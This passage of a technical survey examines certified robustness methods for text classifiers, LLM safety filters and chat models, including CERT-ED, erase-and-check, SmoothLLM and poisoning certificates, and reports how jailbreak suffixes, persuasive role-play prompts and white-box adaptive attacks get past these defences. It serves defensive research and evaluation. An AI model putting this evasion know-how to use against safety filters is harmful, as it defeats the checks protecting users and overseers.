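Votes are rarely unanimous, so CERT-ED uses 1,000 copies to choose the label and a separate 4,000 to estimate the vote shares. Each certificate has at most a 5% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. Bound propagation and LipsLev don't have this sampling error.

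The guarantee also applies to the vote over all possible copies, but a working system votes over only a sample of them. Suppose an attack lowers the label's true share to 54%, which still counts as robust. A vote of 100 copies would then go against the label roughly one time in five, and a vote of 1,000 about one time in 200. A service that uses few copies to save money therefore gets less protection than its certificates suggest.

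### How many edits CERT-ED certifies

Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested CERT-ED and RanMASK using a RoBERTa classifier trained on texts with words deleted or masked. They tested three deletion or masking rates, and the table gives results at 80% for AG-News, 95% for satirical news and 90% for the other collections. The radius is the median number of word edits certified, which for RanMASK covers substitutions only.

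| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | CERT-ED: accuracy, radius | RanMASK: accuracy, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3%, 2 | 93.9%, 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 | 86.9%, 2 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 | 97.7%, 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3%, 6 | 97.9%, 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1%, 8 | 90.1%, 7 |

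These budgets are small. Six words are less than 3% of a typical email in the spam collection, and TextFooler changes about nine words in a typical news item, while the certificate there covers two. But the guarantee reduces accuracy only slightly, except on film reviews, and it covers any replacement word, including words that would not be on any synonym list.

Film reviews and spam emails have almost the same average length, but the certified radius is three times as large for spam. Evidence of spam is usually spread over the whole message, while the verdict of a review can depend on one adjective. A large radius isn't always desirable for reviews, since as few as two word edits can reverse the correct verdict.

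The deletion rate limits the radius however confident the classifier is. These are the results for spam at different rates, with the radius that a unanimous vote would certify:

| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | Median radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 98.2% |
| 80% | 3 | 3 | 97.8% |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.8% |
| 95% | 13 | 10 | 97.8% |
| 99% | 68 | 25 | 84.2% |

At deletion rates up to 90%, at least half the emails reach the maximum radius the rate allows. At 99%, the classifier sees only two or three words of a typical email and makes many more mistakes. Such high rates don't work for short texts. At 99%, about two thirds of the copies of AG-News items would be empty, and accuracy falls to 25%, the same as guessing among four labels.

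The vote often helps against attacks larger than the certified radius. On AG-News, TextFooler lowered accuracy to 22.1% for ordinary RoBERTa but only to 56.1% for CERT-ED. The second figure may overstate CERT-ED's robustness, because any attack still running after ten minutes counted as a failure, and attacking a vote takes much longer than attacking a single classifier.

The main practical drawback is the amount of computation. CERT-ED has to run the classifier 5,000 times to certify one text, which took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds on a powerful graphics card. RanMASK took longer, 4.0 to 17.8 seconds, because its masked copies are as long as the original.

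### Adapting the deletion rate to the length

At a fixed rate of 90%, a copy of a 30-word message keeps about 3 words, while a copy of a 900-word message keeps about 90, which may be far more than the classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore raise the rate for longer texts. For a text of n words, the deletion rate is

max(d₀, 1 − k/n),

where d₀ is a minimum rate and k is the number of words a copy of a long text should keep on average. With d₀ = 0.9 and k = 23, the values for the spam emails, a 900-word message has a deletion rate of 97.4%. The most substitutions a unanimous vote could certify rises from 6 to 26.

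Insertions and deletions are now harder to cover because they change the length of the text and therefore the deletion rate. Even when a copy loses an inserted word, the remaining text has a slightly different distribution from a copy of the original. The method uses new bounds that allow for this difference. The program tries one budget after another, checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and stops when it can no longer guarantee the answer. These checks take less than 5% of the running time.

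A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and uses training data to find how many words to keep from each text in a group. The table gives accuracy and average certified radius, with d₀ = 0.9 for AdaptDel. Yelp is a collection of business reviews with five possible ratings.

| Dataset | CERT-ED at 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
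| Film reviews (IMDB) | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel+ more than doubles the radius for spam and unreliable news, but barely improves it for business reviews. The classifier got 69.3% of the business reviews right without smoothing, and considerably fewer with any of the three methods.

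### What 30 orders of magnitude means

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues report an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts a certificate covers, not in the number of edits it tolerates. With a vocabulary of 50,265 words, a 228-word email has about 3 × 10^39 versions with six substitutions and about 8 × 10^75 with twelve. Doubling the edits from six to twelve thus multiplies the number of texts by more than 10^36.

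Counting the texts each certificate covers is useful for comparing certificates that allow different operations. CERT-ED and RanMASK both have a median radius of 6 for spam, but CERT-ED covers at least ten times as many texts because it also allows insertions and deletions. However, the count is easy to misread as a measure of protection, because nearly all the texts it includes contain random words that no spammer would choose.

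The gain of 30 orders of magnitude also looks larger because it is measured against CERT-ED at a deletion rate of 90%. At 95%, CERT-ED certified a median of 10 edits for spam, with 97.8% accuracy. Compared with that version, AdaptDel+ covers about 10^6 times as many texts, which corresponds to roughly one more edit, and its accuracy is almost a percentage point lower. The result for unreliable news is similar.

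## Certificates for safety filters and chat models

A safety filter is a classifier, so all the certificates described so far could apply to it. It is also easier to certify than most classifiers, because someone seeking forbidden content succeeds only when the filter labels a harmful prompt harmless. A certificate can therefore cover only harmful prompts. Chat models are harder to certify because they answer in free text, and something has to decide which answers count as safe.

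### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues based their certified filter on this asymmetry. Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs an ordinary safety filter on the prompt and on many shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these texts harmful.

The attacker may add up to d tokens to a harmful request but can't alter the request itself. Which shortened versions the procedure needs depends on where the added tokens may go:

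- *Suffix.* The attacker adds tokens at the end. The procedure erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d.
- *Insertion.* The attacker adds one unbroken block anywhere. The procedure erases every possible block of up to d neighbouring tokens.
- *Infusion.* The attacker scatters tokens throughout the request. The procedure erases every possible set of up to d tokens.

To prove this, let P be a harmful request that the filter detects, and let an attacker add at most d tokens in the permitted places.

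1. One of the shortened versions lacks exactly the added tokens, so it equals P.
2. The filter labels P harmful, and one such label is enough, so the procedure rejects the altered prompt.

The proof holds however the attacker chose the tokens and however the filter works. If the filter's answers are partly random, the procedure is at least as likely to catch the altered prompt as the filter is to catch P.

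Researchers can therefore measure certified accuracy without running any attacks, just by testing the filter on unaltered harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench, a public set of 520 such requests. With the chat model Llama 2 as the filter, certified accuracy was 92%. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they had trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 requests held out from training. When they ran DistilBERT without erasing and attacked it with 20 added tokens, it caught none of the requests.

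### Where the cost of a larger budget goes

The 92% holds for 5 added tokens and for 20, because the filter's accuracy on P doesn't depend on d. A larger budget instead requires more checks and leads to more false alarms. These are the checks for a prompt that is 30 tokens long when it arrives, including anything an attacker added:

| Mode | Budget | Checks, including the unaltered prompt |
|---|---|---|
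| Suffix | Up to 20 tokens | 1 + 20 = 21 |
| Insertion | One block of up to 20 tokens | 1 + (30 + 29 + … + 11) = 411 |
| Infusion | Up to 3 scattered tokens | 1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526 |

Covering 20 scattered tokens would take more than a billion checks. On one graphics card, the DistilBERT version needed about 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. It needed 4.6 seconds for up to four scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. The Llama 2 version is much slower, and the researchers stopped at blocks of 12 tokens and at three scattered ones. They knew of no existing attack that scatters its tokens, and included this case mainly to show that the method could handle such an attack.

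Each check also gives the filter another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, independently each time, the procedure would reject about 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks, 34% with 411 and 99% with 4,526. Real errors are far from independent because the shortened versions share most of their words, and the measured results were much better. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98%. Even with six scattered tokens, DistilBERT passed 99.2%. DistilBERT's training data included shortened safe prompts labelled safe, and Llama 2 had instructions to answer "not harmful" whenever a request was unclear or incomplete.

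These safe prompts were easy, though. ChatGPT wrote them, they averaged about 14 tokens, and they asked about subjects such as solar energy and Halloween. A harder case would be "How do I make a bomb shelter?" Erasing the end leaves "How do I make a bomb", so if the filter recognises that shorter request as harmful, the procedure has to reject the question about shelters. The guarantee requires the procedure to reject every text that begins with a recognised harmful request and continues for at most d tokens. Some of those texts are harmless, and a better filter can't remove these false alarms.

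The certificate does not cover paraphrased requests or requests hidden in a story longer than the budget, because both fall outside the perturbation set. It also does not cover attempts to make a harmless prompt look harmful, which Kumar and colleagues think make little sense. That is true for users writing their own prompts, but someone might plant text in a document to make an assistant refuse to process it.

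The paper also tests quicker versions that give up the certificate. One checks a random 30% of the shortened texts, and still caught more than 90% of harmful requests with 20-token suffixes, in under 0.03 seconds each. A 30% sample usually leaves out the original request, so the filter must often have recognised a version with some attack tokens left or some of the request missing. Another version repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the text look most harmful to the filter, and caught over 94% after nine steps. But these suffixes targeted the filter alone, and an attacker who knew about the quicker procedures might do better.

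### One flag or a majority

The smoothing methods in the last section decide by majority vote, while erase-and-check treats a prompt as harmful if even one of its shortened versions is flagged. Kumar and colleagues calculated how much of their guarantee for suffixes would remain if erase-and-check used a majority vote instead. When the procedure erases up to d tokens, a majority vote can certify at most d/2 added tokens, so a budget of 20 would shrink to 10 at best. With a longer suffix, the versions that still contain part of it could outnumber the rest, and all of them might look harmless. A majority vote would also require most shortened versions of a harmful request to look harmful, although many have lost important words.

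Rejecting an input after a single flag is practical for a filter, which only has to accept or reject. A chat model also has to produce an answer, and discarding every answer after one suspicious result would often leave the user without one.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied voting to the chat model itself. They had noticed that suffixes found by GCG, a gradient-based attack that typically produces gibberish, are fragile. Changing a small percentage of a suffix's characters often cut the attack's success by more than a factor of ten. Their defence works as follows:

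1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each.
2. The chat model answers every copy.
3. A judge, which is usually another program, decides whether each answer is a jailbreak.
4. The defence returns one of the answers on the winning side, with a tie counting as safe.

The guarantee concerns the probability that the returned answer is not a jailbreak. If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability α, this is

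P(safe answer) = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With 10 copies, α = 0.7 gives about 0.95, while α = 0.2 gives about 0.03. With 20 copies, the figures are 0.98 and 0.003. The vote makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely overall, so adding copies lowers the chance of success when most of them fail.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable, which means that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. Then α is the probability that at least k of the random changes land in the suffix. If the prompt has m characters, the suffix has s of them and the defence changes M, this is approximately

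α ≈ Σ C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over all i from k upwards.

In the experiments on Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Suppose k is 8. Changing 10% of the prompt means 16 changes, of which about nine hit the suffix on average. That makes α about 80%, and ten copies give a safe answer about 99% of the time. Changing 5% means only eight changes, all of which would have to hit the suffix, so α falls below 1% and the formula provides practically no guarantee.

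GCG, the attack that inspired the defence, succeeded 98% of the time on the chat model Vicuna and 51% of the time on Llama 2. With more than six copies and random character replacements, its measured success rate fell below 1% on both. Against PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request in persuasive English, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

The defence requires the model to produce N answers instead of one, each from a damaged copy of the prompt. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. The defence also depends on the judge. When the researchers changed 20% of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several common judges classify that reply as a jailbreak.

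The guarantee's main weakness is that it depends on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM's formula covers only suffixes that stop working after k changes, whereas CERT-ED's certificate covers every text within its budget. Nobody can verify that future attacks will meet SmoothLLM's assumption, and an attacker who knows the defence has a reason to look for suffixes that still work after random changes. Robey and colleagues tried an attack adapted to SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one, but the failure of one attack doesn't show that the assumption holds for others.

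### A probabilistic version of the assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after a fixed number of changes. They took 500 harmful requests, attacked 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with GCG and PAIR, and then altered more and more characters of the attack text. Success declined gradually and levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, the curve was approximately

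success after i changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376 i) + 0.013.

The fitted curve never falls below 1.3%, so no value of k satisfies the strict assumption. An exponential decline is plausible if an attack depends on a few critical characters. If each change has the same chance p of hitting one of them, the attack survives i changes with probability (1 − p)^i. PAIR's success rate generally declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher value, presumably because a persuasive paragraph still makes sense with several typing errors.

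Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if, after at least k changes, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. Setting ε to zero brings back the rule that k changes always defeat the attack. The new lower bound for a single copy is

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k changes land in the suffix).

The worked example sets ε to 5%. On the curve above, attack success drops below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and 24 changes, α is at least 0.93. Ten copies would give a safe answer more than 99.9% of the time, above the example's target of 95%.

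That figure relies on an unsupported step, because the definition is about one suffix but the curve averages over many. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the time, in which case the vote would almost always defeat it. Or it could mean that 5% of the suffixes survive nearly every change. Those suffixes would win the vote however many copies the defence made, so overall protection would stay at about 95%. An attacker could then keep the suffixes that work and discard the rest.

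The method also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that users need to fit a new curve for each combination of model and attack. The result is best understood as a forecast of how well SmoothLLM will do against known attacks.

### Filters and prompts under white-box attack

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, bounded the robustness of such defences from both sides. For the upper bound, they gave an attacker full knowledge of each defence and 20 added tokens. The table shows the share of 50 AdvBench requests that the model still refused:

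| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Specially optimised safety prompt | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 62% | 68% | 64% |
| Random masking of tokens | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 82% | 86% | 82% |

The first four defences are deterministic, so they treat the same prompt the same way every time. They did much better when the attacker prepared the suffixes without access to the defence. In that case, the same attack on Llama-3-8B left 98% to 100% of requests refused under all four. These figures are rough because a program counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, but a drop from nearly 100% to zero is too large for that to explain.

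SmoothLLM failed in about a third of cases, far more often than in the tests by Robey and colleagues. Chen and colleagues suspect that even the results for the randomised defences are much too favourable. Twenty tokens are enough to add an instruction such as "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous", which might well cause a detector to classify the request as harmless. They think randomness makes successful prompts harder to find but doesn't remove them, so they also wanted a lower bound.

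### The knapsack bound

For the lower bound, Chen and colleagues certify a detector rather than a chat model. The detector examines many noisy copies of a prompt and measures the share that look harmful. If this share reaches a threshold τ, the system treats the prompt as harmful. The budget is a number of token substitutions, and the certificate holds however the attacker chooses them.

Suppose a detector flags a share p of the noisy copies of a harmful prompt x as harmful, and an attacker submits x′ instead. The certificate gives a lower bound on the share flagged among noisy copies of x′. The bound treats the detector as a black box and assumes the worst-case detector consistent with p.

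Finding that detector is a version of the knapsack problem, the puzzle of choosing which items to pack. Each possible noisy copy z is an item. Its weight is the probability that x produces z, and its value is the probability that x′ produces z. The packed items are the copies that the detector flags. Their total weight must equal p, and the least favourable detector minimises their total value. Packing the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight first, and taking a fraction of the last item if necessary, achieves this minimum, which is the lowest possible share for x′.

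Masking gives a simple example. Suppose the noise hides each token independently with probability β, and the attacker substitutes d tokens. Copies that hide all d positions are equally likely for both prompts. The altered prompt can't produce any of the others, which have a total weight of 1 − β^d and a value of zero. The least favourable detector flags those first, so

share for x′ ≥ p − (1 − β^d).

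This bound has the same form as CERT-ED's deletion bound. The knapsack method also handles noise that replaces tokens with random ones, where the ratios take more than two values. Chen and colleagues prove that no better bound can be derived from p alone, so a stronger certificate would need more information about the detector.

### What the certified radii mean

With 10% of tokens masked or replaced, these were the average certified radii on the 50 requests, in token substitutions:

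| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

These results depend on an extremely low threshold. The system treats a prompt as harmful if 46 in a million noisy copies look harmful, whereas an ordinary vote would require half. For masking, the bound shows how large a share of the original prompt's copies the detector has to flag:

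| Certified substitutions | Share of copies flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.005% |
| 2 | 99.005% |
| 3 | 99.905% |
| 4 | 99.995% |
| 5 | More than 100%, so impossible |

At this noise level, a threshold of one half would make it impossible to certify even a single substitution. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 10%, the average radius in the configurations they examined fell to zero for both kinds of noise.

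The low threshold makes the method similar to the single-flag rule of erase-and-check, with the same drawback. If the detector mistakes even one in 10,000 noisy copies of a harmless prompt for a harmful one, the system rejects the prompt. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing ordinary prompts from a public benchmark, but they caution that the results aren't an independent estimate of the false alarm rate.

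Certification also takes a lot of computation, with each certificate using a million noisy copies of one prompt. Using 10,000 instead lowered the average radius from about 1.6 to 1.4. A service that applied the rule would also need many copies, because on average only one in about 22,000 copies of a prompt exactly at the threshold is flagged.

A radius of two may be close to the largest sensible one for such short requests, because changing a few words can make them harmless. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens one would have to replace in each request to remove its harmful meaning. By their estimate, the largest sensible radius averaged 2.12, only slightly above the 2.02 for GPT-4o.

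They report a larger figure, 6.41, for Llama-3-8B in what they call the suffix-attack setting. They left the first 10 tokens of the request unchanged, added padding at the end, and applied random replacement to everything after those 10 tokens. The figure counts substitutions within that region. It does not mean the detector withstands any appended suffix of six tokens, and the certificate does not cover insertions or deletions.

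The noise level and the threshold largely determine the radius in this setting, as the results for masking show. The last column follows from the bound, for a detector that flags every copy:

| Share of tokens masked | Average certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.87 | 4 |
| 25% | 6.57 | 7 |
| 50% | 12.35 | 14 |
| 100% | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The averages come close to the maximum because the detector can usually recognise the request from its beginning, which the noise leaves unmasked. Kumar and colleagues count about 16 tokens in the average AdvBench request, so the first 10 contain most of a typical one. When the noise masks everything after those 10, later text can't affect the result. The radius is then unlimited, but the detector also can't detect anything harmful after the tenth token.

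Chen and colleagues describe two ways to extend the method to the chat model itself. The first would certify that the model doesn't begin its answer with "sure", the opening that many attacks are designed to force, but it wouldn't stop attacks designed to force a different opening. The second would use a judge to label the model's answers to the noisy prompts, then certify the share labeled safe. They expect useful certificates of this kind to be difficult to obtain without more information about the model, and they report radii only for detectors.

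### CluCERT and the filtered prompt

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies a chat model's answers on tasks where each question has one correct label or number. A language model ranks the words in the text by importance, and the method keeps only a fixed number of them. It then makes 1,000 copies of this shortened text, replacing random words with synonyms, and discards copies whose meaning seems to differ from that of the main group. ChatGPT-3.5 answers the remaining copies, and the method returns the most common answer.

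If the shortened text has n words and each copy leaves s of them unchanged, the method certifies d substitutions when the winner's lead over every other answer exceeds

2γ × (1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)).

The expression in brackets is the probability that a copy retains at least one changed word, as in the masking bound. The new factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the probability that such a copy gets a different answer. These are the average certified radii, in words, with the same shortening step for both methods:

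| Method | Film-review sentences | News topics | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| CluCERT without discarding copies | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The method was also almost seven times as fast as an earlier one that used a language model to fill in masked words. The abstract mentions jailbreak defence, but the paper's results cover these three tasks and two attacks on the classifiers.

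These radii count changes to the shortened text, but an attacker changes the original prompt. Replacing one word in the original could alter the ranking, so that several words enter or leave the shortened version. A certificate for the submitted prompt would need to limit how many words can change this way, and Wang and colleagues don't provide such a limit. SmoothLLM and erase-and-check avoid the problem because their calculations start from the submitted prompt.

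The factor γ weakens the guarantee further. The proof requires its worst-case value over all permitted changes, but nobody can measure that, so the researchers use the winning answer's share of the vote instead. This is valid only if the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a copy shows a changed word. It also makes the test most lenient when the model is least certain. The lead the winner needs is 10% smaller than in the worst case when it has 90% of the vote, but 40% smaller when it has 60%.

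The proof also assumes that two texts produce identical copies whenever the noise replaces all the words in which they differ. This holds for masking, because the mask symbol is the same for every word, but not for synonym substitution, where the replacement depends on the original word. If an attacker changes "good" to "awful", the noise replaces "awful" with a word such as "terrible", and the attacker's change in meaning survives.

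Suppose a school math problem says that Tom has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and asks how many he has. If a certified radius of 1 covered every one-word change, the model would have to answer 8 even after the 5 became a 6. A model that solves such problems correctly will answer 9, so the certificate can't guarantee robustness to arbitrary substitutions. At most, it could cover substitutions that keep the meaning, and it would then have to define which words count as synonyms, as Jia and colleagues did with their lists.

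## Whether the guarantees carry over to instruction-following models

The problem about Tom's apples breaks one of the assumptions behind certificates for classifiers, and chat models can break others. Anyone who concludes from such a certificate that an assistant is safe relies on four premises:

1. Every text in the perturbation set deserves the same answer as the original.
2. The output is one of a few labels, so "the same answer" has a clear meaning.
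3. The model still does its job on the noisy copies that the certificate uses.
4. Attackers stay within the budget.

Spam filtering satisfies the first three fairly well. Changing a few words rarely turns spam into ordinary mail, there are only two labels, and CERT-ED's classifier stayed accurate when it saw only a tenth of the words.

### Whether nearby prompts deserve the same answer

"Forward this email to Anna" and "Don't forward this email to Anna" differ by one inserted word. If an assistant had a certified radius of one on the first request, so that no single insertion could change what it does, the certificate would prove the assistant faulty, because it would have to ignore the word "don't".

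Chen and colleagues, who certified safety filters with the knapsack bound, describe the same limit for harmful requests. Let K be the fewest tokens whose information must be removed to make a request harmless. A perfect judge of meaning would change its verdict once those K tokens are replaced, so its radius can be at most K − 1. If the harm depends on one verb and one object, K is 2 and the largest sensible radius is 1.

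A filter's certificate can exceed this limit. In one experiment, GPT-4o filled in the masked words, and a detector based on Llama-3-8B then judged the result. The average certified radius was 2.76, higher than the 2.12 that the researchers had estimated as the largest sensible average. By that estimate, the certificate for some requests covered texts that were no longer harmful. GPT-4o could apparently guess a harmful request from its context even when the decisive words were gone.

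Added text causes the same problem, because an appended instruction to refuse can make a harmful request harmless. In one example from Chen and colleagues, four added tokens are enough, while many tests allow 20.

A filter can reject everything close to a harmful request, but an assistant has no similar default. No single response suits every request close to "Forward this email to Anna", except perhaps a refusal, and refusing them all would make the assistant useless.

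### What counts as the same output

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain why certificates for labels don't simply extend to generated text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. A model also generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token assumes the first nine are unchanged, so it no longer applies if an attack changes the third.

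A guarantee for a whole passage is therefore only as strong as the guarantee for its weakest token. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the budgets needed to change each token, the budget needed to change anything in the first L tokens is

min(r₁, r₂, …, r_L).

Suppose each token has a 95% chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. Then only 0.6% of 100-token answers would survive unchanged.

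Most changes in wording don't matter, though. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish *stability*, which means that an attacker can't change any token of the model's output, from *validity*, which means that an attacker can't make the model produce an output from a list of harmful ones. An attack that makes cleaning advice begin with "To clean" instead of "You should clean" breaks stability but does no harm. Validity fails if the advice recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which releases toxic gas. Exact wording does matter in some places, such as a quantity of 2.3 grams in a chemical procedure.

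Overall similarity to the original answer is not a good substitute for either property. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) notes that a response can stay similar as a whole while a crucial name, relation or conclusion changes.

Ghitu and Wicker's certificates protect against poisoned training data. Their method splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every token, so one poisoned example can corrupt only one model. Suppose 20 models complete the phrase "mix the bleach with", and 13 vote for "water", 4 for "cold", 3 for "warm" and none for "ammonia". An attacker who controls five of the models that chose "water" can make "cold" win by 9 votes to 8, but needs seven to make "ammonia" win by 7 to 6. Making the output harmful thus takes more corrupted models than merely changing it, so validity is easier to guarantee than stability.

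The difference was large in tests with OLMo-1B, a small open model, and 20 parts. These are the average numbers of tokens certified with the basic voting method:

| Poisoned examples | Stability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 19.3 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 9.2 |

The validity figures measure how far the models can get before an attacker could force the next token of one particular harmful answer. An attacker who would accept a paraphrase has many other targets, and nobody can list them all. Validity therefore works best when the forbidden outputs are few enough to list.

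Ghitu and Wicker certified the choice of a tool against poisoned training data. They trained 500 small models on 50,000 examples of requests that called for one of 150 tools, and the models voted on which tool to call. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to force a different valid call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, so many of the certified choices were presumably wrong even without an attack. Voting took 150 seconds per request on one graphics card, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

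None of this protects against a malicious prompt, as Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge. A poisoned training example affects only one model's vote, but every model receives the same prompt, so an attacker could change all the votes at once.

### Whether a model can follow a noisy instruction

If each word of the instruction "Translate the second paragraph into French, but leave the names unchanged" is deleted with 90% probability, about one of the eleven words remains on average, and nearly a third of the copies are empty. A few surviving words may be enough for a spam filter, but a model usually needs several particular words together to follow an instruction.

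The deletion bound makes the conflict precise. At a deletion rate d, even a unanimous vote can guarantee a majority after one substitution only if d is above 50%. Suppose the model needs just the words "translate", "second", "paragraph" and "French":

| Share of words deleted | Copies that keep all four words | Substitutions a unanimous vote can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 0 |
| 50% | 6% | 0 |
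| 90% | 0.01% | 6 |

Any rate high enough to certify something leaves the full instruction in fewer than one copy in sixteen. Most of the votes would then come from copies with part of the instruction missing, which the model would have to guess. Even when those votes agree, the winning response may well perform the wrong task or ask what the user meant.

Heavy noise also interferes with the simpler task of recognising harmful requests. When Chen and colleagues masked more of the tokens given to their Llama-3-8B detector, its average certified radius fell from 1.82 tokens at 10% masking to 0.94 at 50% and 0.12 at 90%.

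Repeating each request five times and randomly replacing a quarter of the tokens raised the average radius from 1.06 to 6.62. Real instructions seldom contain such repetition, and a word such as "don't" may appear only once.

Another remedy is to repair the noisy text before the model reads it. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the repair changed a request to "hack into" a corporate network into a request to "log into" one. That is a good result for a safety defence, but the model answered a different request from the one the user made, and the same could happen when the request is legitimate. Repair also needs a capable model. When Vicuna or Llama-3 repaired the text, the certified radius was zero because they often failed to follow the repair instructions.

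Better models may tolerate more noise, but the improvement needed is large. Romanou and colleagues found that larger models did not fully overcome surface errors, even though the typing errors they tested were far milder than deleting half the words.

### An audit with fluent attacks

A certificate's practical value depends on how many real attacks fall within its budget. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (August 2026) tested six defences against jailbreaks written in ordinary language. These prompts use role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios rather than a short string of gibberish. The researchers collected 100 of them from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. This produced 13,800 records, including different settings and some longer conversations.

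Before looking at the data, the researchers wrote down the assumption each defence depends on and predicted what the results would look like if that assumption failed. SmoothLLM assumes that a few character changes destroy the attack. A role-play prompt still makes sense with several typing errors, so they predicted that SmoothLLM would not reduce the attack's success rate. Erase-and-check assumes that removing the end of the prompt exposes a plain harmful request. They predicted that its success rate would stay the same however much text it erased.

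Another model judged the responses, and people checked a sample of its verdicts. The table gives the attack success rates for the single-message prompts. The last two columns show the only models that answered any of them without a defence:

| Defence | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.16% | 20% | 43% |
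| Vote after masking and refilling words | 10.66% | 36% | 28% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.53% | 11% | 52% |

Both predictions held. With erase-and-check, the success rate was 13.16% whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Half a prompt averaged 198 tokens, about ten times the suffix budget in most of the original tests. The perplexity measure flagged none of 3,000 records because the attacks read like ordinary text.

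The small differences between the averages mean little. Erase-and-check and the perplexity filter can only block prompts, so they cannot make a model answer something it would have refused. Yet the measured attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with erase-and-check, and from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter. These increases must come from random variation or from the way the researchers ran and scored the tests. The rise on Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%, would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the defence had no effect, which is weak evidence among 30 combinations of model and defence. The clearest improvement was on Granite 4.1, where masking and refilling words halved the success rate.

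Four of the audited models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so no defence could improve on their results, and the averages depend almost entirely on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The attackers also did not adapt to the defences, so the success rates may understate what an attacker who knew about them could achieve. This doesn't weaken the finding that the defences failed, because such an attacker could have used the same prompts.

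Chen and colleagues independently found that adding noise can make a model refuse fewer attacks. One of their attacks places several worked examples in the prompt instead of a short suffix. Vicuna refused 66% of these requests with no defence, but only 30% when the defence masked tokens and 16% when it replaced them at random. They acknowledge that their certificates don't cover such long, natural-looking attacks.

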